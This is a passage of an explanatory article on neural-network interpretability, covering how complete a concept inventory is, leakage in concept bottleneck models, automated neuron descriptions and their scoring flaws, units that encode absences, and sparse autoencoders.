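M can't exceed F because decoding the scores and running the rest of the network is one function of the scores. If the activations change by some distance, the later layers' outputs change by at most L times that distance. With L = 2 and R = 0.3, incompleteness is at most 0.6.

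The result assumes a fixed network, split at a fixed layer, with numerical outputs such as class scores. The errors must be finite, and the limit that uses R also requires a finite L. The guarantee covers only the distribution of inputs used to compute the errors. It doesn't depend on how the encoder was trained, so researchers could apply it to probe scores for "tree", "car" and "dog" if they trained a decoder for those scores.

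L × R is a loose limit on F. Kůr and colleagues tested five kinds of autoencoder on ResNet-50, an image classifier. F was about a quarter of L × R immediately before the final layer and about a tenth at an earlier point, partly because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that barely affect the output. In an extreme case, failing to reconstruct a staircase unit with no outgoing connections would increase R but leave F and M unchanged. A large reconstruction error therefore isn't evidence that the list lacks a concept the network uses.

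F seems to be a much better guide. Kůr and colleagues trained other models to recover the outputs from the concept scores, and these models reduced the error by at most about 9%. Researchers who can run the network can measure F directly, so they have little reason to rely on L × R. But a low F doesn't give the concepts names or meanings, and Kůr and colleagues note that these need separate evaluation.

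### How a good score can hide a gap

A concept list's completeness depends on which output researchers try to recover. In the ELUDE experiments, the same 112 labels and photographs explained nearly all of the network's classifications as indoor or outdoor, but fewer than half of its classifications into 16 groups. Researchers who tested only the indoor-outdoor task could reasonably call the list complete for that task, but not for the network.

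The choice of inputs matters just as much. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a set of cartoon robots to test concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on predicted concepts. The robots belong to two invented types, Glorps and Drents, depending on features such as whether their feet are pointy or flat. The feet come in ten styles, but the training robots had only six. Skirzyński and colleagues made a list of concepts that named each of these six styles but had no general concept for pointy feet.

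| Concept list | Accuracy on familiar feet | Accuracy on unfamiliar feet |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts that determine the type | 93% | 91% |
| List based on the training robots | 92% | 77% |

These figures are for a standard bottleneck model after the researchers corrected any concepts it had predicted wrongly. If they had tested only robots with familiar feet, the incomplete list would have seemed almost as good as the correct one.

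The network may also encode concepts missing from the list that it hardly uses. Another model in the same experiment represented each concept with several numbers instead of a single score. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet predicted from these numbers with 99% accuracy whether the feet were pointy or flat. The model hardly used this information, so a measure based on its outputs would largely miss it.

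A high score also doesn't show that the list includes the concept a particular unit encodes. Suppose the invented scene classifier is right on 900 of its 1,000 photographs, including 36 stairwells, and guessing gives 10% accuracy. A list without "staircase" lets researchers recover all the correct answers except those for the stairwells, for an accuracy of 86.4%. Its completeness is (0.864 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or about 0.96, even though it leaves out the only concept that the staircase unit encodes. Yeh and colleagues also define a score for each class, which would make this gap obvious.

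Even a score for each class can fail to reveal a missing concept if a listed concept closely correlates with it. In the earlier banister example, the labels "banister" and "staircase" agree on 985 of the 1,000 photographs, so a model given only the banister labels could predict most of the network's decisions about staircases. Completeness measures how well the listed concepts predict the output, so it can be high even when the network relies on something else.

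### When concept scores carry extra information

Concept scores are often graded numbers, and a number meant to represent one concept can contain information about others. In concept bottleneck models, researchers call this *leakage*. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as information about the answer that is in the graded scores but not in the yes-or-no concepts.

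In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues credit Margeloiu and colleagues with showing that leakage occurs when a model learns the concepts and the final task together, and show that it can occur even when the model learns the concepts first. They trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", in handwritten digits, but removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The correct labels were always "no", so they couldn't help to tell odd digits from even ones. A second network still told odd from even with 69% accuracy using the first network's concept scores, compared with 50% for guessing, because the scores varied with the overall appearance of the digits.

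Another of their experiments left out a relevant concept. The answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had scores for only two of them. With yes-or-no labels, the two listed concepts determine the answer when they agree, but when they differ, one can only guess. The best possible accuracy is therefore 75%, which gives a completeness of 0.5 if the full model is always right.

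Mahinpei and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random "yes" case a higher score than a random "no" case. The AUC was 0.875 with the yes-or-no labels and 0.999 with the graded scores. Each of the two graded scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The model had encoded information about the missing concept in the scores for the other two, so a completeness score based on them would have been close to 1. Adding an extra, unnamed score to the bottleneck didn't solve the problem, because that score didn't consistently capture the missing concept.

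Leakage can make even a meaningless list look complete. In a layer of 512 units, scores along 512 random directions will almost always determine the activations exactly, unless researchers trim or round the scores. Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage increased as they added random concepts. Researchers who report completeness from graded scores should therefore compare their list with an equally long list of random directions.

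ELUDE avoids this problem by using people's labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues also applied it to a concept bottleneck model that identifies birds through 112 attributes. The correct attribute labels explained only 29.4% of the model's choices, barely more than the 26.6% they explained for an ordinary network. Adding eight directions raised the bottleneck model's figure to over 80%, so its attribute scores contained much information that the labels didn't.

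Researchers have several ways to check for leakage:

- *Replace graded scores with yes-or-no answers.* Skirzyński and colleagues did this with models whose concept lists or labels came from automated methods. Accuracy fell by about as much as when they supplied the correct concepts, so the models had been relying on the extra information in the scores.
- *Shuffle the labels.* *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains models after moving each image's concept labels to another image. The labels no longer reveal anything about the image or its class, so accuracy above chance is a sign of leakage.
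- *Compare each score with its concept.* *CBM-Bench* (2026) calculates what share of the uncertainty about the class each one removes. If a score removes 35% and the correct label removes 20%, the leakage is 0.15.

Yes-or-no answers only partly solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture more about simple images than one might expect.

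*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers shouldn't always try to eliminate leakage, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 concepts for identifying birds, a model without leakage was 47.6% accurate. A model with 500 additional unlabelled activations reached 73.3% and predicted the listed concepts almost as well. With suitable training, it also responded properly when someone corrected a concept.

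This is a good argument for letting a model use information that its list lacks, particularly when a separate part of the model holds that information, but it doesn't help anyone measure what the list leaves out. The gap of 25.7 percentage points is informative only because Espinosa Zarlenga also tested a model that couldn't use the extra information.

### Hiding concepts on purpose

None of these measures shows how often an ablation study will wrongly dismiss a unit. Researchers can estimate this by hiding concepts they already have:

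1. Run the study with the full list and identify labelled units that do damage when removed.
2. Hide some concepts, both from the list and from the abilities scored after each ablation.
3. Repeat the matching and the ablations, using the study's usual rule for judging a unit irrelevant.
4. Count how many of the useful units whose concepts are now hidden the study judges irrelevant.
5. Restore the concepts, hide a different set and repeat.

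Suppose researchers hide the concepts used to label ten useful units. Three units get labels from other concepts, and seven become unlabelled. If the researchers then judge six of those seven irrelevant, they have wrongly dismissed 60% of the ten useful units.

The share of dismissed units that are useful need not be 60%, because it depends on how many unlabelled units are useful, which the calibration can't measure. Take the earlier 100-unit layer, with its 60 unlabelled units, and assume that the study dismisses every unit that encodes nothing and again misjudges six in seven of the useful unlabelled units. If 30 of the unlabelled units are useful, the study wrongly dismisses about 26 of them and correctly dismisses the 30 that encode nothing, so about 46% of the dismissed units are useful. If only five are useful, it wrongly dismisses about four and correctly dismisses 55, so the share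 is about 7%.

The result also depends on which concepts researchers hide. If they hide "bus" but keep "autobus", a bus unit will probably keep a sensible label, so they should hide closely related concepts together. The test is also limited to concepts that somebody has already named and labelled. Missing concepts such as "vertical rails" may be harder to detect, and the true error rate would then be higher. Researchers can also repeat the test while keeping every concept in the outcome measure. If far fewer units are then wrongly dismissed, the main problem is which concepts the study scores, not how it labels units.

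Several experiments resemble this calibration. Oikarinen and colleagues deleted half of a concept's labels to test scoring methods, but they didn't hide whole concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues, Espinosa Zarlenga, and Skirzyński and colleagues all left out concepts, but they measured the effect on concept-based models. These experiments show that the approach is practical, but none of the researchers counted the units wrongly judged irrelevant in an ablation study.

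### What if there is no complete list?

A more basic objection is that a network may have no finite list of concepts to discover. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes this case in a 2024 essay, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith accepts that networks represent many concepts as directions in their activations, but doubts that everything a network has learned takes this form.

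One difficulty, as with counts of polysemantic neurons, is deciding what counts as a single concept. For example, "dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds. Longer lists can also make an explanation worse. Three colours and three shapes need only six concepts, but a large enough list could include all nine combinations, such as "red circle", and miss the simpler pattern. In the extreme case, a list with a separate entry for every input in the dataset would be complete for those inputs but explain nothing about how the network handles a new one.

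A network may also have a skill that it doesn't represent anywhere as a concept. A chess program might choose one move over another because of a search through many possible continuations. It must represent the choice somewhere, but the reason may exist only in the search as a whole. Other parts of a computation may have a clear role but no meaning in terms of the input, like a variable that counts how many times a step has been repeated.

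These arguments are about what could happen inside a network, not how often it does. Smith says there is considerable evidence that networks explicitly represent many interesting things, and thinks they are worth looking for. The objection applies mainly to plans to declare a network safe after listing all its features.

If there is no finite list of a network's concepts, nobody can calculate what percentage of them an inventory contains. Researchers can still measure how well the inventory predicts a particular output on particular inputs. The six concepts that explained 95.7% of indoor and outdoor choices, for example, are nearly complete for that task.

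## How can one find the concept that an unlabelled unit encodes?

A low completeness score shows that an inventory lacks something the network relies on, but not what any particular unit encodes. Researchers can find that out without the inventory by collecting the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and looking for what they have in common, as Mu and Andreas did when they recognised the vertical rails. Even an old language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many to examine by hand, so researchers now mostly have another model write the descriptions.

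### Describing a unit in free text

Most methods go through some version of these steps:

1. Run the network on a large set of inputs and keep those that activate the unit most strongly.
2. Show them to a model and ask for a short description of what they share.
3. Have a model predict the unit's activations on other inputs, using only the description.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

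An early system for images, MILAN, covered the first two steps. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) explains how it represents each unit by 15 images, masked to show only the regions where the unit is most active. To teach MILAN how people describe such sets, the researchers collected three human descriptions for each of about 20,000 units in seven networks. MILAN then looks for the description d with the highest value of

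log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d).

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe the image regions E with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit. Subtracting the second term penalises vague phrases. Suppose p(d | E) is 0.20 and p(d) is 0.10 for "animals", while the values for "grass near animals" are 0.15 and 0.001. The scores are −1.15 and −0.52, so the more specific description scores higher.

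MILAN described one unit as responding to splashes of water, a concept with no clear equivalent in the inventories of Bau and colleagues or Mu and Andreas. It also found units sensitive to faces in networks trained on photographs with blurred faces, where an auditor might not have thought to look. But it misdescribed brass instruments as noodle dishes, and its description of a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. *CoSy* (2024) points out that MILAN's dependence on its collection of human descriptions limits its use on other tasks.

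*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) avoids the need for labelled photographs by using CLIP, a model that measures how well a piece of text fits an image. The method scores every word on a list against every photograph, then gives each unit the word whose scores most closely match the unit's activations across the photographs. The list can therefore be long, but it can still leave out a concept such as "staircase".

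In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then used the description to simulate the neuron's activation on each word of other passages. Each description's score was the correlation between the simulated and real activations.

This score depends heavily on the choice of passages. Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" only after "don't", and GPT-4 describes it as a neuron for the word "stop". On "please don't stop now", the real activations are 0, 0, 9, 0 and the simulated ones are 0, 0, 10, 0, so the correlation is 1. Adding "the bus stop", where the neuron stays at 0 but the simulation again gives 10 for "stop", lowers the correlation to 0.65.

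More than 1,000 of the neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI reported that people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. It also found that scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

Later methods are designed to produce more specific descriptions. For neurons that encode several concepts, Liu and colleagues use a second model to split a description into separate conditions. *ADAG* (2026) describes the text that activates a neuron separately from the continuations the neuron promotes, which would help with a case like the "John" neuron. For a model trained only on Python code, the interpretability platform Neuronpedia found that the usual instructions produced labels such as "snippets of code", while instructions written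 for Python produced "for loop and its iterable". Neuronpedia also described that model's positive and negative activations separately. One unit's strongest positive activations were on the keyword "for", and its strongest negative ones were on the function "sorted".

### High scores for poor descriptions

Even the highest-scoring descriptions from 2023 performed poorly on new inputs. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each, they had a language model list words and phrases that fitted the description, put these into sentences and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and checked whether these fitted the description.

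On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the phrases that fitted its description, and only 50% of the phrases that activated it fitted the description. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday".

The original score could miss such errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score can reflect the mistake only if "2001" appears in a random passage. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is about 0.5%.

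Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons had the causal roles that their descriptions suggested. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, replacing the activations of neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as replacing those of neurons chosen at random. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked far better, so choosing by description had missed neurons that mattered. The researchers found no task where changing a single neuron had the predicted effect, which could also mean that these concepts are spread over many neurons.

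Newer scoring methods take less compute, but their test items can reveal the answers. In *fuzzing*, a language model reads a description and several excerpts with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for features of GPT-2 small. Excerpts that did not activate the feature had an average of 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for those that did.

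A rule that only counted the marks was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of excerpt, while the language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time. The rule required the number of marks in the inactive excerpts as an input. A version without this input reached 90.2% on new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

A score of 83.8% is poor evidence for a description, since a rule that ignores descriptions does better. The language models may not have used this shortcut, and removing it didn't change the score of the model Chen tested. The data from 2023 have a similar weakness. For 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. A rule based only on the order of the passages in the files, which list the most activating ones first, reached 0.227.

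Chen recommends comparing every score with the score of the best rule that doesn't use the description, and with the score for a shuffled description taken from another feature. When Chen cut passages at random points to remove the cue from position, one scorer's correlation was 0.331 when it used the right descriptions and 0.013 when it used shuffled ones. The right descriptions therefore contained some information about the features, though far from all of it.

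*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes *natural language autoencoders*, a recent technique that uses reconstruction instead of prediction. One model turns a whole layer's activations into text, and another turns the text back into activations. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that accurate reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activations, not that it describes their role correctly.

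### Making new inputs to test a description

Researchers can also create inputs that contain the proposed concept and see whether the unit responds. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this for image classifiers in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. They keep only units whose strongest activations are far above their typical ones, because a unit that responds about equally to everything may have no clear concept to find. They take the 20 images that activate a unit most, crop them to the most active region and sort the crops into groups, in case the unit responds to several things. They then use CLIP to propose two concepts for each group and an image generator to make new pictures of each concept. The *activation rate* is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the original photographs did.

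Image crops that strongly activated one unit suggested two descriptions, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of the beards activated the unit 26% of the time, and pictures of the coats 98%. The crops alone could not have shown which description fit better.

Across the units of ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this gain comes from discarding the worst-performing proposals, since the average was 73% without that step. The proposals come from a fixed list of about 3,000 common words, so the procedure can't propose a concept missing from the list, even though it can reject a wrong one. On satellite images, which look unlike the generator's pictures, the rate fell to 75%.

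Ji and colleagues also removed single units by setting them to zero. Removing one that responded to cats' eyes mainly affected accuracy on types of cat, as one would expect from its description.

Neuroscientists have begun to test descriptions of real neurons in a similar way. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) studies neurons in two visual areas of macaque monkeys using *digital twins*, computer models of the neurons. For each neuron in one of these areas, V4, the researchers wrote one description of what activates it and another of what suppresses it, then generated images from both. The activating images pushed 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, and the suppressing images pushed 97.6% below the 5th percentile. Random images had these effects on only about 10% of neurons.

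### Units that respond when something is missing

Finding a unit's concept may require describing what suppresses the unit. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied units that are more active when a concept is absent. The images that activate such a unit most strongly will not show the concept, so any method that uses only those images will miss it.

Hesse and colleagues define an *encoded absence* by comparing two versions of an input that differ only in whether they contain a concept. If adding the concept lowers a unit's activation, the unit encodes the concept's absence in that context.

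A network can build such a unit with a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the concept, plus some other source of activation. Suppose w is 1 if a photograph shows a wall, s is 1 if it shows a staircase, and both are otherwise 0. A later unit computes

activation = max(0, 3w − 4s).

The unit's activation is 3 for a wall without a staircase and 0 for a wall with one. The inputs that activate it most strongly all show bare walls, so a researcher would probably label it a wall unit. The positive activation comes from the wall here, but it could equally come from a constant added to every input.

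Zero ablation of this unit also makes later layers treat every bare wall as if it had a staircase, because the unit's value is 0 when a staircase stands against the wall.

Hesse and colleagues adapt two common methods to reveal these absences. One is *attribution*, which estimates how much each part of an image raises or lowers a chosen output. Researchers usually apply it to images of the class that the output represents. But if a network recognises Irish setters partly by the absence of a spaniel's snout, photographs of setters will contain no snout to highlight. They therefore compute the attribution for "Irish setter" on photographs of other classes, where a spaniel's snout can receive a negative value because it lowers that output. Attribution is noisy, so a negative value alone doesn't prove that the network encodes an absence.

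The other method is to search for the inputs that activate a unit least. This search has to use the unit's value before the network replaces negative numbers with 0. In the example, a photograph with neither a wall nor a staircase gives 0, and one with both gives 3 − 4 = −1. After the replacement both are 0, which hides the staircase's effect.

One of their simpler tests used a small network that learned to detect whether an image contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 red, blue or purple ones. For the output that signalled the absence of a green pixel, ordinary attribution and the most activating patches highlighted only the other colours, while both adapted methods picked out the green pixel.

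They then tested three networks trained on ImageNet. For each unit in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. The table gives the average activations:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
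| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The least activating patches reduced activation significantly more than random patches did for all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. Some reduction was expected because the researchers chose these patches for their low activations. The counts therefore show that nearly every unit has something that suppresses it, but not that its main function is to signal an absence.

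Hesse and colleagues also tested the "AND NOT" parts of Mu and Andreas's formulas. Patches showing the excluded concept lowered activation hardly more than random patches did (2.51 against 2.53 in VGG19). A formula with "NOT" describes where a unit is inactive but doesn't show that the excluded concept suppresses it.

The absences often involved closely related classes. For example, parts of Leonbergers, another breed of dog, suppressed one unit that was important for recognising Border collies. To test whether such signals affect predictions, the researchers found the most important unit for each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, then pasted in eight patches that suppressed it. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing a Leonberger is also positive evidence for "Leonberger". When the researchers prevented every unit's activation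 from rising, so that the patches could only suppress, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. Suppression therefore does affect predictions, but most of the 84% came from what the patches added.

Overlooking an absence can also leave a bias in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on images of skin lesions in which every benign lesion and no malignant one had a colourful patch beside it. A standard correction penalises the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. The network can still learn that a missing patch means malignant, so the researchers added a penalty for that too.

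| Training | Accuracy with no patches | Accuracy with patches on malignant lesions only |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty for using the patch's presence | 77% | 41% |
| Penalties for using its presence and its absence | 81% | 59% |

The 81% equals the accuracy of a network trained without the bias, but the 59% shows that the patch still has some influence. All these experiments used image classifiers, and Hesse and colleagues leave language models to future work.

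### Learning the list from the activations

Instead of describing one unit at a time, researchers can have a sparse autoencoder learn a whole inventory. It turns a layer's activations x into features, then turns the features back into an approximation x̂. In the simplest version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the features' activations).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps few features active at once. Nobody supplies any concepts, so a feature for staircases can emerge even if no human list includes them. Researchers still have to describe each feature, using the same methods as for neurons. The research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

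The inventory depends on how many features the researchers allow. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the language model Gemma-2-2B. They scored how well a unit's or feature's activations separate 14 categories of encyclopedia article, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.405 for the components of the model's hidden state, 0.621 for the smaller dictionary and 0.680 for the larger one.

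Many features were still shared across parts of speech. For each of four parts of speech, Fereidouni and colleagues picked the 80 features with the highest average activation. In the smaller dictionary, about 18% of all the features picked were in all four sets, compared with about 38% for the model's own components. Setting features to zero removed a concept no more precisely than setting the model's own components to zero, doing better in only 19 of 40 comparisons. Weakening each feature in proportion to how likely its activation was to come from the target concept did better in 38 of 40.

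A learned inventory also leaves things out. As EleutherAI notes, a sparse autoencoder cannot reconstruct activations perfectly. Researchers call the reconstruction error *dark matter*. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of this error. They also found that larger dictionaries mostly do poorly on the same passages as smaller ones, so adding features may not be enough to capture what is missing.

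Autoencoders are especially likely to leave out rare concepts. If a concept produces an activation of 10 on one input in 100,000, leaving it out adds 10²/100,000, or 0.001, to the average squared error. Leaving out a concept that produces an activation of 1 on every tenth input adds 0.1, a hundred times as much. An autoencoder with room for only one of them will learn the common one, even if an auditor is looking for the rare one.

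A good description score also doesn't show that the features reflect what the network learned. Chen cites Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues, who found that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, or given random feature directions, score nearly as well as ordinary ones. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) also cite results in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes. But a probe needs labels, so it can't replace an autoencoder when nobody knows which concepts to look for.

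### Concepts that no expert had listed

A network may also have learned a concept that has no name. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players might not know.

They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse alternatives from its search, and looked for directions in its activations that consistently separated the two. They then kept only the concepts that were both teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero improved on new positions after training on examples of it, and novel if activations from AlphaZero's own games captured it better than activations from human games did.

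Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in some of them, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions. But the sample was small, and practice may explain some of the improvement. The concepts were also directions across a layer, not single units. Still, the method shows that researchers can test a concept before anyone has put it into words. They need only a set of examples from which a person or another network can learn to recognise new cases.

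### When is a proposed concept good enough?

A proposed concept should first predict the unit's activations on inputs not used to propose it. These should include random inputs and inputs that almost fit the concept, as well as inputs that activate the unit strongly. The predictions should be more accurate than those from a shuffled description or from any rule that ignores descriptions.

Changing the concept in an input should then change the unit's activation, while everything else stays the same. Suppose a researcher is choosing between "staircase" and "banister" for the unit in the scene classifier, and has an image editor that can add or erase either one:

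| Test | "Staircase" | "Banister" |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs with the concept that activate the unit | 95% | 87% |
| Photographs in which erasing the concept turns the unit off | 94% | 4% |
| Photographs in which adding the concept turns the unit on | 90% | 2% |

Both names predict the unit's activity well, because banisters and staircases usually appear together. The edits show that it responds to staircases. If a unit encodes the absence of a concept, adding the concept should turn it off and removing the concept should turn it on.

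If the network uses the unit, ablating it should also harm tasks that need the concept, and more than it harms other tasks. For the staircase unit, the tasks that need the concept might include recognising stairwells and fire escapes. The researcher should choose them before seeing the results, because when hundreds of tasks are tested, performance on at least one will nearly always get worse. The researcher should also check whether the result depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resample ablation led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

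A unit can still encode a concept that passes the tests on inputs but fails the ablation test. The network may not use the unit, or other units may compensate when it is ablated. The tasks that depend on a concept also aren't always obvious from its name. For example, ablating the earlier brightness unit h2 makes the network worse at detecting staircases.
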